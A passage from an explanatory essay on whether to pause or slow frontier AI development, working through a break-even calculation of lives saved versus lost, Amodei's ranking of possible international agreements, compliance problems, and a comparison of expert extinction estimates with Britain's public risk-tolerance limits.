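They also think that waiting makes a halt harder. Today the largest training runs need huge data centres, which inspectors can find. As algorithms improve, developers will need less computing power to reach the same ability, so dangerous work will become easier to hide. And if AI research becomes automated, the time between a convincing warning and a loss of control could be too short for any government to act. They conclude that policymakers who insist on clear evidence will act too late.

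A rough calculation shows when a halt would save lives. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, generously, that advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths, and that a halt delays it by ten years. The delay then costs 300 million lives. With 8.2 billion people alive, the halt saves more lives than it costs if it reduces the chance of extinction by more than

300 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 3.7 percentage points

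Someone who thinks ten years of research would cut the risk from 50% to 10% should strongly favour a halt, even without counting future generations. Someone who thinks the risk is only 1% should oppose a halt, because the risk can't fall by the 3.7 points needed to justify one. A person who expects less from AI medicine would accept a halt for a smaller reduction in risk.

The benefit of slowing down depends on people using the time well. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense when campaigners proposed one in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He compares studying them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He finds today's models far more informative, so he expects much from an extra year or two. His argument supports slowing down now, but it also suggests that researchers would learn less during a very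 long halt, because they would have no new models to study.

Compliance is the other serious difficulty. Huamani and Chan report that Amodei ranks possible international agreements from easiest to hardest: a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, shared tests before release, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a full pause. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute calls the coordination that a slowdown needs "highly unrealistic" in today's world. China has called the American proposals a "Cold War tactic", according to the headline of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. Supporters of a halt can reply that rivals have signed arms treaties when each believed it might be destroyed without one, and that few governments yet believe this about AI. The easier agreements on Amodei's list would also help build the inspections a halt would require.

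### What experts can settle and what voters must decide

Experts can estimate how likely a disaster is, what a measure would cost and how much it would help. They have no special authority on how much risk is acceptable, or for what benefit. Societies already make such choices. Britain's safety regulator says an activity that benefits society should not normally expose members of the public to a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000. It considers a yearly risk below 1 in 1,000,000 broadly acceptable, and expects people to reduce risks between those levels as far as is reasonably practicable.

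Extinction would kill everyone, so each person's chance of dying in one is the chance that it happens, and policymakers can compare the experts' estimates with these limits. The specialists' 3% by 2100 is about 1 in 2,600 a year, nearly four times the British maximum. The superforecasters' figure is about 1 in 20,000 and the sceptics' about 1 in 64,000. Both are below the maximum but far above one in a million, so a regulator who applied the ordinary standard would still expect AI companies to take reasonable precautions.

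Voters may find that standard too strict or too lax for AI. It was written for factories and power stations, whereas AI might threaten everyone at once and might also cure most diseases. A seriously ill person might accept more risk than a healthy parent of young children would, if it meant a faster cure. People can also reasonably disagree about how much weight to give the interests of foreigners and future generations, and about who should bear the burden of proof.

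An official advising a legislature can keep these questions separate. The official reports the experts' range of estimates, what each measure would do, and the break-even probabilities. The legislators then choose the acceptable level of risk, explain how they counted the benefits, and answer to voters for both. Altman's statement that slowing AI down "will be well worth this cost" combines a prediction about safety, on which he has unusual knowledge, with a judgement about what people should give up for it, on which his view should count no more than any other citizen's.
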